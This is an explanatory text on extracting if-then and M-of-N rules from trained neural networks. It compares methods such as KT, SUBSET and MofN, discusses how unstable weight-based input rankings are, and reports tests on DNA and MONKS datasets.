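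How much an input affects the choice between two conclusions depends on the difference between its weights for them, not the size of either weight. V3's weights for G2 and G3 are −5 and −4, the largest in those two rows, but they differ by only 1, so V3 hardly affects the choice between them. In a network where the highest sum wins, adding 100 to every conclusion's weight for V1 would change no decisions, because all the sums would change by the same amount. V1 would then have the largest weight for every conclusion and look like the most important input. So in such a network, one can't apply the large-weight heuristic to one output without looking at the others.

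Partial-RE ranks the weights and then applies the same kind of test. Taha and Ghosh (1999) presented it in *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks*, along with a more thorough method, Full-RE. According to Kamruzzaman and Hasan, Partial-RE sorts a unit's positive and negative weights into two lists in descending order. Starting with the highest positive weight, it searches for single inputs that can switch the unit on regardless of the others. Each such input gives a rule whose certainty factor, a measure of belief in the rule, equals the unit's activation.

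For example, a logistic unit might have weights of 9, 3 and −2 on inputs x1, x2 and x3, and a threshold of 4. If x1 is true, the worst case is that x2 is false and x3 is true, which gives a net value of 9 − 2 − 4 = 3 and an activation of 0.95. The rule IF x1 is true THEN the unit is on therefore holds with a certainty of at least about 0.95. There is no such rule for x2 alone, because its weight of 3 is less than the threshold.

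Partial-RE is meant to extract only the most important rules. If a unit has weights of 6, 4, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 7, a search for single inputs finds no rules, because the unit needs two conditions to activate. Full-RE is meant to extract all the rules. It accepts inputs of any kind, not just true-or-false ones, and works with any activation function that never falls as the net value rises.

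### SUBSET: looking for every sufficient combination

The quick method from the previous section finds one shortest guaranteed rule, but that rule may miss many of the cases in which the unit is on. Covering the rest requires a search. Towell and Shavlik wrote a program called SUBSET to represent this search approach, which they considered the state of the art in 1993, and compared their own method against it.

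In its simplest form, such a search tests every single input, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. Whenever a group is sufficient to keep the unit on, it becomes a rule. At the end, the program deletes any rule that merely adds conditions to a shorter one. SUBSET itself handles positive and negative weights in separate steps, and the five-input unit from the first section, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9, shows how:

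1. Find groups of positive-weight inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold. There are three: x1 with x2 (10), x1 with x3 (10), and all three together (14).
2. For each group, find the smallest sets of negative-weight inputs that could bring the sum back down. The first two groups exceed the threshold by only 1, so x5, with its weight of −4, could switch the unit off. The third exceeds it by 5, so x5 could not.
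3. Write a rule for each group, with the requirement that none of its blocking sets is completely true.

This yields the same three rules as before. In the third step, SUBSET gives each collection of blocking sets its own name. It writes IF x5 is true THEN blocked, and then IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT blocked THEN the unit is on. The extra name is useful when a group has several blocking sets. For instance, if x6 and x7 could switch the unit off only when both are true, the rule would need only one of them to be false.

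The signs of the weights reduce the search by determining which condition each input can contribute, as the first section explained. The sizes reduce it further by letting the program dismiss many groups of weights without adding them up. For example, if the largest weight does not exceed the threshold by itself, no other single weight will. Duch describes a common search order that follows from this, in which the program tries the inputs with the largest weights first, then combinations of the two largest, and continues until the rules reach a maximum length.

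### How KT prunes the search

The KT (Knowledgetron) algorithm preceded SUBSET and searches in much the same way. Fu (1991) introduced it in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* and reported success in detecting wind shear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous to aircraft, from infrared sensor readings. KT also looks for rules that switch a unit off, which Fu called disconfirming rules. These can be much simpler than the rules for "on". In the five-input unit above, every rule for "on" has three conditions, but x1 being false is enough to switch the unit off, because the other positive weights add up to only 8.

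KT, as described in the US patent Fu (1995), *Translation of a neural network into a rule-based expert system*, first searches for combinations of at most k positive-weight inputs that would switch the unit on if all negative-weight inputs were false. For each combination, it determines which negative-weight inputs must be false. It repeats the process with the signs exchanged to find the rules for "off". Once a combination proves sufficient, KT does not test larger combinations that contain it.

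An example from *A Hybrid Heuristic-Exhaustive Search Approach for Rule Extraction* shows how much testing this can avoid. A unit has positive weights of 3.7, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and a threshold of 3.6. Its four inputs form 15 possible combinations. The input with a weight of 3.7 is sufficient alone, so the seven larger combinations that include it need no testing. The input with a weight of 3.5 is not sufficient alone, so neither are the two with smaller weights. Among the remaining pairs, 3.5 with 1.5 and 3.5 with 0.5 are sufficient, but 1.5 with 0.5 is not. The combination of all three needs no testing because it contains a sufficient pair. Five sums are therefore enough to classify all 15 combinations, and they give three rules. With a limit of k = 1, KT would find only the first rule and miss every case in which the unit is on without that input.

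KT also discards combinations that cannot reach the threshold within the limit on conditions, using the largest unused weight to bound how much the sum can still grow. The thesis gives an example with weights of 1.1, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5, a threshold of 3.7 and a limit of three conditions. The combination of 1.1 and 0.5 has room for one more input. Adding the largest unused weight, 2.0, would bring the sum to only 3.6, so KT discards the combination and every extension of it.

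When KT checks for the worst case, it counts only "non-conflicting" inputs, which the thesis defines as inputs that are not negatively correlated. Suppose a network that classifies mushrooms has a weight of −3 for "the cap is red" and −2 for "the cap is brown". If every cap has exactly one colour, the two inputs can reduce the sum by at most 3, not 5. Ignoring the impossible case gives shorter rules. But negatively correlated inputs can still occur together occasionally, and a rule that assumed they never do could fail in those cases.

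Whether a unit's weights support a rule also depends on how the inputs are coded. To illustrate when KT can stop adding negated conditions, the thesis uses a unit with weights of 1.1, −3.0, −0.5 and −1.5 and a threshold of 2.0. It treats the absence of the second input as a contribution of +3.0, which takes the sum to 2.1 in the worst case. This is correct if false counts as −1, as in MACIE. But Fu restricts activations to the range from 0 to 1, where a false input contributes nothing. The sum could then never exceed 1.1, so the unit would never be on and its weights would support no rule.

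### Preparing the network and joining the layers

Fu's patent recommends a ranking step before KT's search. After a first round of training, this step keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights into each unit, regardless of sign, and sets the others to zero. In the patent's example, a unit has weights of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the user keeps four, the three smallest become zero. Those three add up to 0.4, almost as much as one of the remaining weights, so removing them can change what the unit does. The network is then trained again so that the remaining weights can adjust. This makes removing weights less risky than it would be in a finished network, because the rules describe the retrained network.

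Between the two rounds of training, Fu also merges hidden units that respond to inputs in nearly the same way. If the cosine of the angle between two units' lists of input weights is close to 1, Fu replaces them with one unit that has their average weights. Unlike BRAINNE's squared differences, the cosine ignores overall size, so the weights 10, −8 and 0 have a cosine of exactly 1 with 5, −4 and 0. This can be a disadvantage here, since units with proportional weights but different thresholds can switch on in different cases.

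After searching each unit, KT chains the rules of the layers together. Fu points out that an input is "positive" or "negative" only in relation to a particular unit. In a network that decides whether mushrooms are edible, the same feature may support one hidden concept that counts toward "edible" and another that counts against it, so its overall effect can depend on the other features. KT also skips implausible combinations of hidden activations when it searches the next layer. For instance, if one hidden unit requires x1 to be true and another requires it to be false, KT doesn't need to look for an output rule that requires both units to be on.

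The patent counts the finished rules as equivalent to the network if their fidelity is at least 95% on a random sample of a tenth of all possible situations. Fu (1994), in *Rule generation from neural networks*, also formally proved that the method is sound, meaning that the rules follow from the network under the method's definitions. Even if every rule is correct, the set may be incomplete, because the limit k can exclude longer rules needed to reproduce some of the network's answers.

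### Why the cost is exponential

Each additional input doubles the number of possible combinations, so 10 inputs have 1,024, 20 have about a million, and 30 have more than a billion. Towell and Shavlik concluded that a full search can exactly reproduce a network only if the network is simple and the problem is small. All the implementations they knew of therefore used a shortcut.

The most common shortcut is to limit the length of the rules. With 20 inputs and at most three conditions, only 1,350 combinations remain. The number grows quickly as the limit rises, though, and 100 inputs with at most five conditions still give about 79 million. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the earliest methods in 1988, limited the numbers of positive and negative conditions separately. According to Duch, they also restricted the depth of the search and considered only conditions that occurred in the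 training data.

Towell and Shavlik objected that a limit on rule length that suits one problem may not suit another. Some tasks need long rules. In one of their DNA problems, existing biological knowledge suggested that even the lowest safe limit could mean examining more than 100,000 sets of inputs. SUBSET therefore limits the number of rules instead of their length. It uses branch and bound, a search that abandons a whole branch of combinations as soon as a bound shows that none of them can succeed. If it keeps up to p positive groups per unit and up to q blocking sets for each group, it produces at most p × (1 + q) rules for that unit, or 60 rules when p is 10 and q is 5.

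Both limits make the rules easier to read but less faithful to the network. A limit on length removes all long rules, even those that cover many cases. A limit on number can keep long rules, but which rules remain depends on the order in which the program finds them. Neither limit changes how quickly the number of candidate rules grows. Pruning by weight size helps most when a few weights are much larger than the rest, because a short combination is then often sufficient and the program can skip every longer combination that contains it. When the weights are similar, few short combinations are sufficient and few long ones can be ruled out, so the search can produce a very large number of rules.

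## What goes wrong when the weights are of similar magnitude?

Suppose a unit has seven true-or-false inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a threshold of 7. Three true inputs give a sum of 6 and four give 8, so the unit is on whenever at least four inputs are true, which happens in 64 of the 128 possible cases. The large-weight heuristic can't rank these inputs because their weights are equal.

Because the weights are equal, all seven inputs have the same influence on the unit's output. Switching any one of them changes the output whenever exactly three of the other six are true, which happens in 20 of their 64 settings. A complete description of the unit therefore has to mention all seven inputs.

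### Thirty-five equally short rules

The method for finding a shortest guaranteed rule still works here. The slack is 14 − 7 = 7 and three free inputs add up to 6, so a rule needs four conditions, for example:

IF x1 is true AND x2 is true AND x3 is true AND x4 is true THEN the unit is on.

But there are 35 ways to choose four inputs out of seven, and with weights this similar, there is no reason to prefer one. Each choice gives a rule that covers only 8 of the 64 "on" cases. Keeping one rule and assuming that the unit is off in all other cases gives 56% fidelity, compared with 50% for assuming that the unit is always off. A complete set needs all 35 rules, because each case with exactly four true inputs satisfies only one of them.

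Methods that use a cut-off do even worse. One that keeps every input with a weight near the maximum keeps all seven, so its rule requires all seven to be true, which is correct but covers only one case. A method that requires a gap, where one weight is at least twice the next, finds none and produces no rule. Limiting the length of rules doesn't help either, because a limit of three conditions yields no rules and a limit of four yields all 35.

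Settling for a rule that usually holds doesn't produce a natural cut-off. If each input is independently true half the time, the results are as follows:

| Conditions in the rule | Chance that the unit is on when they hold | "On" cases covered (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64 |
| 1 | 66% | 42 |
| 2 | 81% | 26 |
| 3 | 94% | 15 |
| 4 | 100% | 8 |

Each added condition makes the rule more reliable but less general. With fewer than four conditions, the remaining inputs still matter.

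### An order that carries no information

Trained weights are almost never exactly equal, so a program can nearly always sort them. Suppose that each weight in the example changes by up to 0.05. Two possible results are:

| Version | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.95 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| B | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.03 | 2.05 | x4, x5, x6, x7 |

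The ranking has reversed, but the unit's output is unchanged in all 128 cases. With changes this small, any four weights add up to at least 7.8 and any three to at most 6.15, so the unit still activates exactly when at least four inputs are true. All 5,040 possible rankings of the seven inputs are compatible with this behaviour.

The top four inputs form a guaranteed rule in both versions, but the two rules share only one condition. Although both rules are true, version A doesn't show that x1 matters more than x7.

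Even fairly large differences between weights can have no effect on the unit's output. With weights of 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1.1, the three largest add up to exactly 7, which does not exceed the threshold, and the four smallest add up to 7.1, which does. The unit is still on exactly when at least four inputs are true. The first input has almost three times the weight of the last, but swapping their values never changes the output.

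Retraining the network may change the order of the weights, because training adjusts them until the network gives the right answers, and all 5,040 orders do that equally well. The order in a particular network may depend on the random weights it started from or on accidents in the training examples. If every order were equally likely, two retrained networks would rank any given pair of inputs differently half the time, and they would have the same four inputs at the top only once in 35 comparisons.

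### Small weights that add up, and weights without a gap

The seven inputs are interchangeable, which is the simplest case. Rules can also fail when many small weights jointly outweigh a large one. Suppose a unit has one input, x1, with a weight of 3, twelve inputs with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 7. The largest weight is three times the next, so a gap method would write IF x1 is true THEN the unit is on. But the small weights add up to 12. When x1 is true, five of the small inputs must also be true for the unit to turn on, and when x1 is false, any eight are enough.

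The one-condition rule has a fidelity of 81% over all 8,192 cases. It correctly identifies x1 as the most influential input, and every shortest guaranteed rule includes x1. But the other five conditions can use any five of the twelve inputs with small weights, so there are 792 equally short rules. Another 495 rules, with eight conditions each, cover the cases in which x1 is false.

In a smooth spread, the weights differ clearly but have no gap. An example is a unit with weights from 8 down to 2 and a threshold of 17.5, which is also on in 64 of 128 cases:

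| Input | Weight | Ratio to the next weight | Settings of the other inputs in which it decides the answer (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 | 1.14 | 30 |
| x2 | 7 | 1.17 | 26 |
| x3 | 6 | 1.20 | 22 |
| x4 | 5 | 1.25 | 18 |
| x5 | 4 | 1.33 | 14 |
| x6 | 3 | 1.50 | 10 |
| x7 | 2 | – | 6 |

Here the order of the weights matches the inputs' real influence, and changes of 0.05 in the weights would not alter it. The choice of how many inputs to keep is arbitrary, though, because influence falls by the same amount at every step and even x7 sometimes decides the answer. A rule needs at least three conditions to guarantee "on". The top three inputs give one such rule, but it covers only 16 of the 64 "on" cases. Covering all 64 takes 17 rules, seven with three conditions and ten with four.

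The weights of a trained network often fall somewhere between exact ties and a smooth spread. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik noted that backpropagation does not naturally sort connections into classes of equal weight. In their later paper, they described the resulting weights as loosely clustered. They had built these networks from existing rules, which gave the important connections similar weights before training. A network that starts from random weights lacks this initial similarity, so its weights may cluster more loosely.

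### How much rankings change after retraining

De Oña and Garrido measured the instability directly in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (2014). They used a survey in which 858 bus passengers in Granada, Spain, rated the overall service and 12 aspects of it, such as speed and cleanliness. They trained 50 networks that each had six hidden units and differed only in their random starting weights. Most of their networks predicted the overall rating with an average error below 5%.

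One of their four ranking methods, connection weights, is the sum over paths that the previous section worked out for the loan network. Its results varied so much between the 50 networks that almost any aspect could come out as very important or unimportant. The other methods were unstable too, although two gave some aspects a narrower range of importance. For example, one always gave bus frequency at least 70% of the maximum importance.

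Averaging over the 50 networks made the results much more consistent. All four methods then ranked frequency first, speed second and information for passengers third. The averages also revealed near-ties that a single ranking would hide. With the connection weights method, safety scored 51.38 and punctuality 51.35, on a scale where the top aspect scores 100.

This kind of instability may be easy to miss in tests on artificial data. *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights* (Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa, 2021) compared three weight-based ranking methods on artificial and real datasets. All three were considerably less stable on the real data.

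Other studies rank inputs by how the network responds to them instead of by its weights. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 20 networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements (435 pairs). They ranked the measurements by SHAP scores, which divide a model's output among its inputs. In 87% of the pairs, the two measurements swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons between networks. SHAP scores for networks are estimates, so the researchers also scored a single network 20 times. Only 11% of pairs were unstable then, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

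The random starting weights may not explain all of the instability, because the paper's standard procedure also changed the split between training and test data in each run. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23% for models made of decision trees.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each group: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the units temporarily switched off during training. They compared two networks' most important inputs only where both networks gave the same answer. On three datasets of tabular measurements, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between those inputs. The differences were smaller for images, where they used another type of network.

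These response-based results differ from the seven-input example, where versions A and B of the unit have different weights but behave identically. If scores based on responses change after retraining, the networks probably respond differently to at least some inputs, even if they are equally accurate. A ranking of weights can change for either reason, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

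### Ties, noise and averages

How often two inputs swap places depends on the gap between their average importance and on how much that gap varies from one training run to the next. Caraker and colleagues give the chance of finding them in the wrong order as

chance of wrong order = Φ(−gap / noise)

where noise is the standard deviation of the difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that, over many training runs, x1 has an average weight 0.03 higher than x2, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.03. The order will then be wrong in about 16% of networks. If the gap doubles to 0.06, this falls to about 2%, and if there is no gap, it is 50%.

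Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated inputs from six datasets. It worked well when the gap was at least half the noise. For closer pairs, it predicted swaps in 40% of comparisons, but they occurred in only 18%.

They also proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously match the model it describes, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order. If two equally good models rank a pair in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model has to change between them, and one that stays the same contradicts at least one model. The only alternative is to report a tie, which leaves the pair unordered. Versions A and B show that the same conflict can arise even when the inputs are uncorrelated.

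Averaging over several networks can reveal such ties. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) found that the importance scores from five training runs were uncorrelated and that averaging them reduced the instability. If all orders of the seven inputs are equally likely, their average weights will approach the same value. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) notes that letting the networks vote on the ranking has a drawback, because some inputs may be equally likely to land in several positions. In the seven-input example, each input would get about a seventh of the votes for every place.

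Near-ties can also take many models to resolve. For one pair of tumour measurements in Caraker and colleagues' decision-tree models, the swap rate was 45% for single models, still 45% after averaging over 10 models, and 30% after averaging over 25. The average ranking may be a good guide to the data, but it describes a group of models and may not apply to the particular network someone needs to explain.

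### Splitting the examples when there is no cut-off

BRAINNE, the ranking method from the previous section, treats a missing cut-off as a sign that the class has alternative definitions and needs more than one conjunctive rule. The seven-input unit is an extreme example, with 35 overlapping alternatives.

Dillon and colleagues describe how BRAINNE then divides the examples of the class, as it also does when the rule it finds is not the only one:

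1. It picks the input with the lowest score above zero. (A low score means a close association with the class.) Inputs with a score of exactly zero go into the rule automatically.
2. It writes two starting rules, one in which the chosen input is true and one in which it is false. If a1 has a score of 0 and a2 a score of 0.1, the rules are IF a1 AND a2 THEN the class, and IF a1 AND NOT a2 THEN the class. It discards a rule that covers no examples.
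3. It builds and trains a new network with the starting rules as its outputs. The rules also serve as extra inputs, each set to 1 for the examples it covers.
4. It analyses the new network in the same way and repeats the process where necessary.

This works reasonably well for a class with few alternatives, such as the earlier class whose members have either a and b, or c and d. After splitting on a, a single rule describes the members without a: IF NOT a AND c AND d. Splitting the other group on b gives two more rules, IF a AND b, and IF a AND NOT b AND c AND d. The three rules cover the class exactly, though the conditions "NOT a" and "NOT b" are unnecessary.

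The seven-input unit is much harder. All inputs have the same influence, so the first split could be on any of them. Splitting on x1 divides the 64 "on" cases into 42 in which x1 is true and 22 in which it is false. In the first group, at least three of the other six inputs must also be true, and in the second, at least four. The remaining inputs are still tied in both groups, so the split has not created a gap.

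Splitting until one conjunctive rule described each group exactly would take 34 splits and produce 35 rules. Twenty would cover just one case each, and most of the 35 would contain conditions such as "x1 is false" that the unit does not require. Each split would also mean training a new network. Dillon and colleagues developed the version with a Kohonen layer to avoid this repeated training. This version tries the ordinary method first and uses clustering only if the class needs more than one rule.

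### Correct rules that repeat themselves

Search methods don't need a gap, because they check which combinations of inputs are sufficient. A full search therefore stays correct when weights are equal, but it describes one simple pattern many times over. Towell and Shavlik illustrated this with a unit A that has equal positive weights from B, C and D and a negative weight of the same magnitude from E. For instance, the weights could be 2, 2, 2 and −2, with a threshold of 3. Their SUBSET program finds five rules, one of them redundant, and keeps four:

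- IF B AND C AND NOT E THEN A
- IF B AND D AND NOT E THEN A
- IF C AND D AND NOT E THEN A
- IF B AND C AND D THEN A

Each rule consists of three conditions from the same list of four. Together, the rules mean that A is on when at least three of {B, C, D, NOT E} hold. A reader can spot this in four short rules, but probably not in the 35 rules of the seven-input unit. A unit with 21 equally weighted inputs, at least 11 of which must be true, would need 352,716 rules.

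Limiting the length of the rules doesn't necessarily keep their number manageable. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik warned that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules". Equal weights could produce that many, since a unit that activates when any four of its twelve equally weighted inputs are on takes 495 four-condition rules to describe. But Saito and Nakano wrote rules directly from inputs to outputs, so we can't attribute their total to a single unit's weights.

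SUBSET had a similar problem with the networks that Towell and Shavlik trained on DNA. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for recognising promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for finding splice junctions, the points where cells cut out superfluous DNA. Despite their length, these lists agreed with the networks on only 87% and 86% of the training examples, respectively. They would have been even longer without SUBSET's limit on rules per unit.

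Towell and Shavlik also printed a much shorter list of rules for promoters, which misclassified about a quarter of the training examples. Three rules in this list, all for one region of the DNA, together meant that at least two of three conditions had to hold. Twelve rules for another region approximated "at least 3 of 7", which would take 35 conjunctive rules to write out in full. A single M-of-N rule can express the whole pattern if a method can identify which inputs belong together.

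## Can rules be built from groups of similar weights instead?

To avoid producing so many repetitive rules, Towell and Shavlik stopped looking for important individual inputs. In their view, a connection matters only as part of a group of connections with about the same weight, and the members of a group are interchangeable. A rule then has to state only how many of the group's inputs must be true, not which ones.

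Grouping similar weights can greatly reduce the number of rules. In the seven-input unit from the previous section, versions A and B ranked the inputs in opposite orders, but the weights average exactly 2 in both. If we treat the inputs as one group with that weight and keep the threshold of 7, both versions give the same rule: IF at least 4 of the seven inputs are true THEN the unit is on. This rule is correct in all 128 cases and replaces 35 conjunctive rules. The unit with one weight of 3, twelve weights of 1 and a threshold of 7 needs 1,287 conjunctive rules, but only two if a rule can specify how many inputs in a group must be true. The unit is on if x1 and at least 5 of the twelve inputs with weight 1 are true, or if at least 8 of the twelve are true.

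### Networks that start as rules

Towell and Shavlik called their method MofN and designed it for networks that start out as rules. A program called KBANN builds such a network from whatever experts already believe about a problem, even if those beliefs are incomplete or partly wrong. Their small example has four rules:

- IF B AND C THEN A
- IF NOT H THEN B
- IF G AND NOT F THEN B
- IF I AND J THEN C

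KBANN makes a unit for each conclusion and gives it a large weight from each of its conditions, positive if the condition must be true and negative if it must be false. B has two alternative rules, so each rule gets a helper unit. KBANN also adds connections with small weights so that training can pick up conditions the experts missed. Towell and Shavlik explain in their earlier paper that the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules before training. Backpropagation then adjusts the network to fit the examples, and MofN turns the trained network back into rules.

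The units keep their names throughout, so an extracted rule can still use "B" where the experts used "B". This assumes that training has not changed what the units stand for. Towell and Shavlik found that the units' meanings were usually stable in their networks.

### The six steps of MofN

1. Group the weights. Each connection into a unit starts as its own group, and the program keeps joining the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
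2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Remove groups that don't matter. The program first looks for groups that could never carry the sum across the threshold, whatever the other groups contribute. It then goes through the training examples, sets each group's contribution to zero in turn, and drops any group whose absence never switches the unit on or off.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed. The activation curve is now at least five times as steep, so that each unit behaves almost like a step.
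5. Write one rule for each unit, which compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Rewrite the rule without numbers where possible. If this would take more than five rules, leave it as it is.

The earlier paper works through a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and the other four have weights of 1.0 or 1.2. The first two steps turn these into three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. With one heavy input true, all four light ones can raise the sum only to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is too low. With two heavy inputs true, the sum is 12.2 without any help. The light inputs therefore never decide the answer, and step 3 removes them. What remains is

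6.1 × (number true of {A, C, F}) > 10.9

or, after step 6, IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} are true THEN Z. This agrees with the original unit in every case. The light group is safe to drop only because of where the threshold is, though. If it were 10.3, one heavy input and all four light ones would be enough to switch the unit on.

When two groups survive, the simplified rule has several parts. Towell and Shavlik give this one for a unit A:

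5.1 × (number true of {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (number true of {X, Y, Z}) > 10

Two inputs from the heavier group give 10.2, which is just enough. One from the heavier group gives 5.1, so it needs two from the lighter group, for a total of 12.1. With none from the heavier group, all three lighter inputs give 10.5. Step 6 therefore writes three rules:

- IF at least 2 of {B, C, D, E} THEN A
- IF at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} AND at least 2 of {X, Y, Z} THEN A
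- IF X AND Y AND Z THEN A

Conjunctive rules would need 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 to cover the same cases.

### Where the steps lose information

Averaging similar weights can change whether a unit switches on. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) show a unit with a threshold of 10, three weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and four smaller weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. Their rule replaces each of the four smaller weights with 3.2, so three of these inputs add up to 9.6 and leave the unit off. But in the original unit, the inputs with weights of 3.5, 3.3 and 3.3 add up to 10.1 and switch it on.

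The rule is wrong in only one of 128 cases, but retraining the threshold can't fix it. Once the four weights are equal, every set of three gives the same sum, but the original unit is on for one of these sets and off for the other three, so step 4 can only find the threshold with the least error.

Step 3 loses information in a different way. Its second test depends on the training examples, so a group that matters only in situations missing from those examples disappears from the rule. But MofN avoids SUBSET's exponential search. Towell and Shavlik estimated that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections into a unit.

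### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on the two DNA problems mentioned earlier, which they chose because each came with examples and a rough set of expert rules. DNA is a string of four kinds of nucleotides, written A, G, T and C.

The promoter data has 106 examples, each 57 nucleotides long. Half are known promoters, and the rest come from a stretch of viral DNA that probably contains no promoters. The network has four inputs per position, or 228 in total. The starting rules required exact matches in several regions and classified every example as a non-promoter, which made them 50% accurate.

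The splice-junction data has 3,190 examples, each 60 nucleotides long. About a quarter contain the start of a superfluous stretch of DNA, a quarter contain the end of one, and half contain neither. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples at random to save computing time. The 21 starting rules, taken from biology textbooks, classified 61% of examples correctly.

They used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. They did this ten times for each problem. Besides SUBSET, they compared MofN with three methods that don't use a network:

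- EITHER edits the starting rules directly until they fit the examples.
- C4.5, the decision-tree program mentioned earlier, uses only the examples.
- LINUS runs C4.5 with the conclusions of the starting rules as extra inputs.

On unseen promoter examples, the MofN rules made significantly fewer errors than those from all four other methods, and about as many as the networks themselves. Alexander and Mozer later put the rules' accuracy at 93% to 96%. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks, and the ordinary rule learners C4.5 and LINUS were statistically indistinguishable, and only SUBSET did much worse. EITHER has no result there because it can't handle negated conditions. SUBSET worked from the same trained networks as MofN, so its errors came from the extraction, not from what the networks had learned.

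Towell and Shavlik suggested that M-of-N rules suit promoters because a protein attaches to the DNA through several possible bonds, and it doesn't matter which ones form as long as there are enough. Rules that can count describe this naturally. By the same explanation, MofN should have less of an advantage where the true pattern is a plain list of conditions, and they expected SUBSET to do as well as MofN there.

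They also measured how often the rules agreed with the networks:

| Problem and method | Overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, since overall agreement can't be higher than both of its parts. The true figure is probably 98% or somewhat less. More importantly, the table covers only training examples, so it doesn't show how closely the rules follow the networks on new cases.

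### What the promoter rules look like

MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections, whereas SUBSET had needed hundreds. One of the nine covers a region about ten nucleotides before the start of the gene. It requires at least two of three listed nucleotides and none from another list. A T at one position counts towards a promoter, and replacing it with a C or a G makes the rule impossible to satisfy. The starting rules had listed only the nucleotides that should be present, so the network had learned which substitutions do harm.

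The network had also learned to ignore all the starting rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. EITHER dropped them too, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of MofN. Towell and Shavlik took the result as evidence that nucleotides outside the two binding regions matter less than biologists had assumed.

In some tests, the MofN rules were slightly more accurate on unseen examples than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction discards many small weights that fit accidents of the training examples. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the promoter networks improved and the rules stayed about as accurate as before, which supports this explanation. But the discarded weights may have caused a particular wrong answer.

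### Tests with a known answer

Because nobody knew the correct rules for the DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik also used two of the MONKS problems, a standard test for learning programs. These problems involve 432 imaginary characters with six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a character is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red.

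In the second problem, a character is a monk if exactly two of six conditions hold. The conditions include a round head, a red jacket and a smile. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, but only one rule if it can count, requiring that at least 2 of the six conditions hold and not at least 3. The problem is hard to learn from examples. In an earlier comparison of 25 learning programs, only four classified all 432 characters correctly.

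Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules by adding, removing or swapping conditions, and built a KBANN network from each damaged version. They then increased the number of training examples until the network, the MofN rules and the SUBSET rules each classified all the characters correctly. In 12 of the 13 comparisons they reported, MofN needed fewer examples than the network. The networks already classified their training examples perfectly by then, but small weights that reflected chance patterns caused mistakes on other characters. MofN recovered the original rules exactly in four of the five versions of the first problem, and added a few useless conditions in the fifth. In the second problem, it found the correct rules every time it classified all the characters correctly.

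SUBSET's results were erratic. It occasionally needed fewer examples than the network, and once fewer than MofN. But for one version of the first problem it never found a correct set of rules, even though the network reliably learned the task from half of the characters.

The 13 comparisons leave out seven damaged versions of the second problem because the networks built from them could not learn their training examples, and MofN can't extract a pattern that a network hasn't learned. A network with random starting weights learned the same problem from 47% of the characters, so a flawed set of starting rules can be worse than none.

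### How much depends on the starting rules?

All these networks had the head start mentioned in the previous section, because KBANN gives the conditions of a rule similar weights before training. It also sets each unit up to be clearly on or off. In their earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik wrote that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions.

There is some evidence that groups can also form without this help. For the splice-junction problem, Towell and colleagues added hidden units that didn't correspond to any starting rule. Each started with random weights close to zero and took a stretch of 20 nucleotides as input. After training, MofN extracted short rules from these units, rarely with more than two different weights and, in the printed sample, with at most six conditions. Of the 20 conditions in that sample, 14 appeared in at least seven of the ten training runs.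 This is more stable than many of the rankings in the previous section, although any two runs shared most of their training examples.

Some of these units still had intermediate activations, so the researchers had to make their activation curves gradually steeper during training. The units were also added to a network whose starting rules already handled much of the task. For networks without starting rules, Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, combined MofN with a training method that pulls weights into groups. The resulting rules did better on unseen examples than those of C4.5.

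### Matching weights to templates

Alexander and Mozer start with the possible rules and look for the one whose ideal weights are closest to the unit's real weights, instead of forming groups and seeing which rule results. Their networks began with random weights, not with rules.

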